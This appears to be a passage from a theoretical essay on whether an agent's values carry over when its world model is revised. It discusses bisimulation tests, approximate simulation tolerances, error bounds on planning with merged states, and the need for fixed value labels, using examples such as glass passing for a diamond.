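The test misses some of the worst cases. The glass that passes for a diamond, the reversed corridor and the line with a hundred places all satisfy a bisimulation. Designers can reasonably tell an agent to stop and ask when the test fails, but they should not let it proceed merely because the test has passed.

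Relying on a pass would require at least three additions. One is a rule for cases where more than one translation passes the test. The agent could look for every translation that passes and act only where they all lead to the same action. If the translations differ only in minor details, it could continue with most of its plans. In the mirror-image corridor, they would send the agent to different ends, so it would have to ask where to stand.

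The test also needs a tolerance, because exact agreement between probabilities is too much to expect. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) explains that engineers who verify control systems already use approximate simulation relations, which allow outputs to differ by up to a stated error. An agent's tolerance should depend on the choice it faces. The switch's expected utility is 0.05 higher than the candle's, so the switch remains the better choice if each value changes by less than 0.025.

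Zennaro and colleagues prove a condition of this kind for translations between models, but their measure of error is stricter than the example needs because it depends on the square root of the probability shifted between outcomes. If the chance of lighting the lamp changes from 0.75 to 0.751, the expected utility of a press changes by only 0.001, but their measure gives an error of about 0.032, so this harmless revision would fail their condition.

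Small errors can also add up over a long plan. Suppose an agent keeps using its old model as a simplified version of the new one, treating several new states as one old state. Zurek and colleagues bound the loss from planning this way when the merged states differ by at most ε, both in their best achievable values and in the values of their corresponding actions. If rewards count for 1 per cent less with each step of delay, the bound is 100,000ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no plan can be worth more than 100, so the bound is useful only if ε is below 0.001. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the agent cannot rely on that.

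The remaining addition is a fixed set of labels for what the agent values, with numbers for how much. If the labels are correct, the ties are settled and the errors stay within the tolerance, the agent will choose among its old actions as it did before. The test would then be sound but still incomplete, because it would reject a change that showed the agent its switch was unreliable. Its soundness would depend mainly on the labels, which cannot be obtained by comparing the steps of two models. For the vault, someone still has to decide whether glass counts as a diamond.
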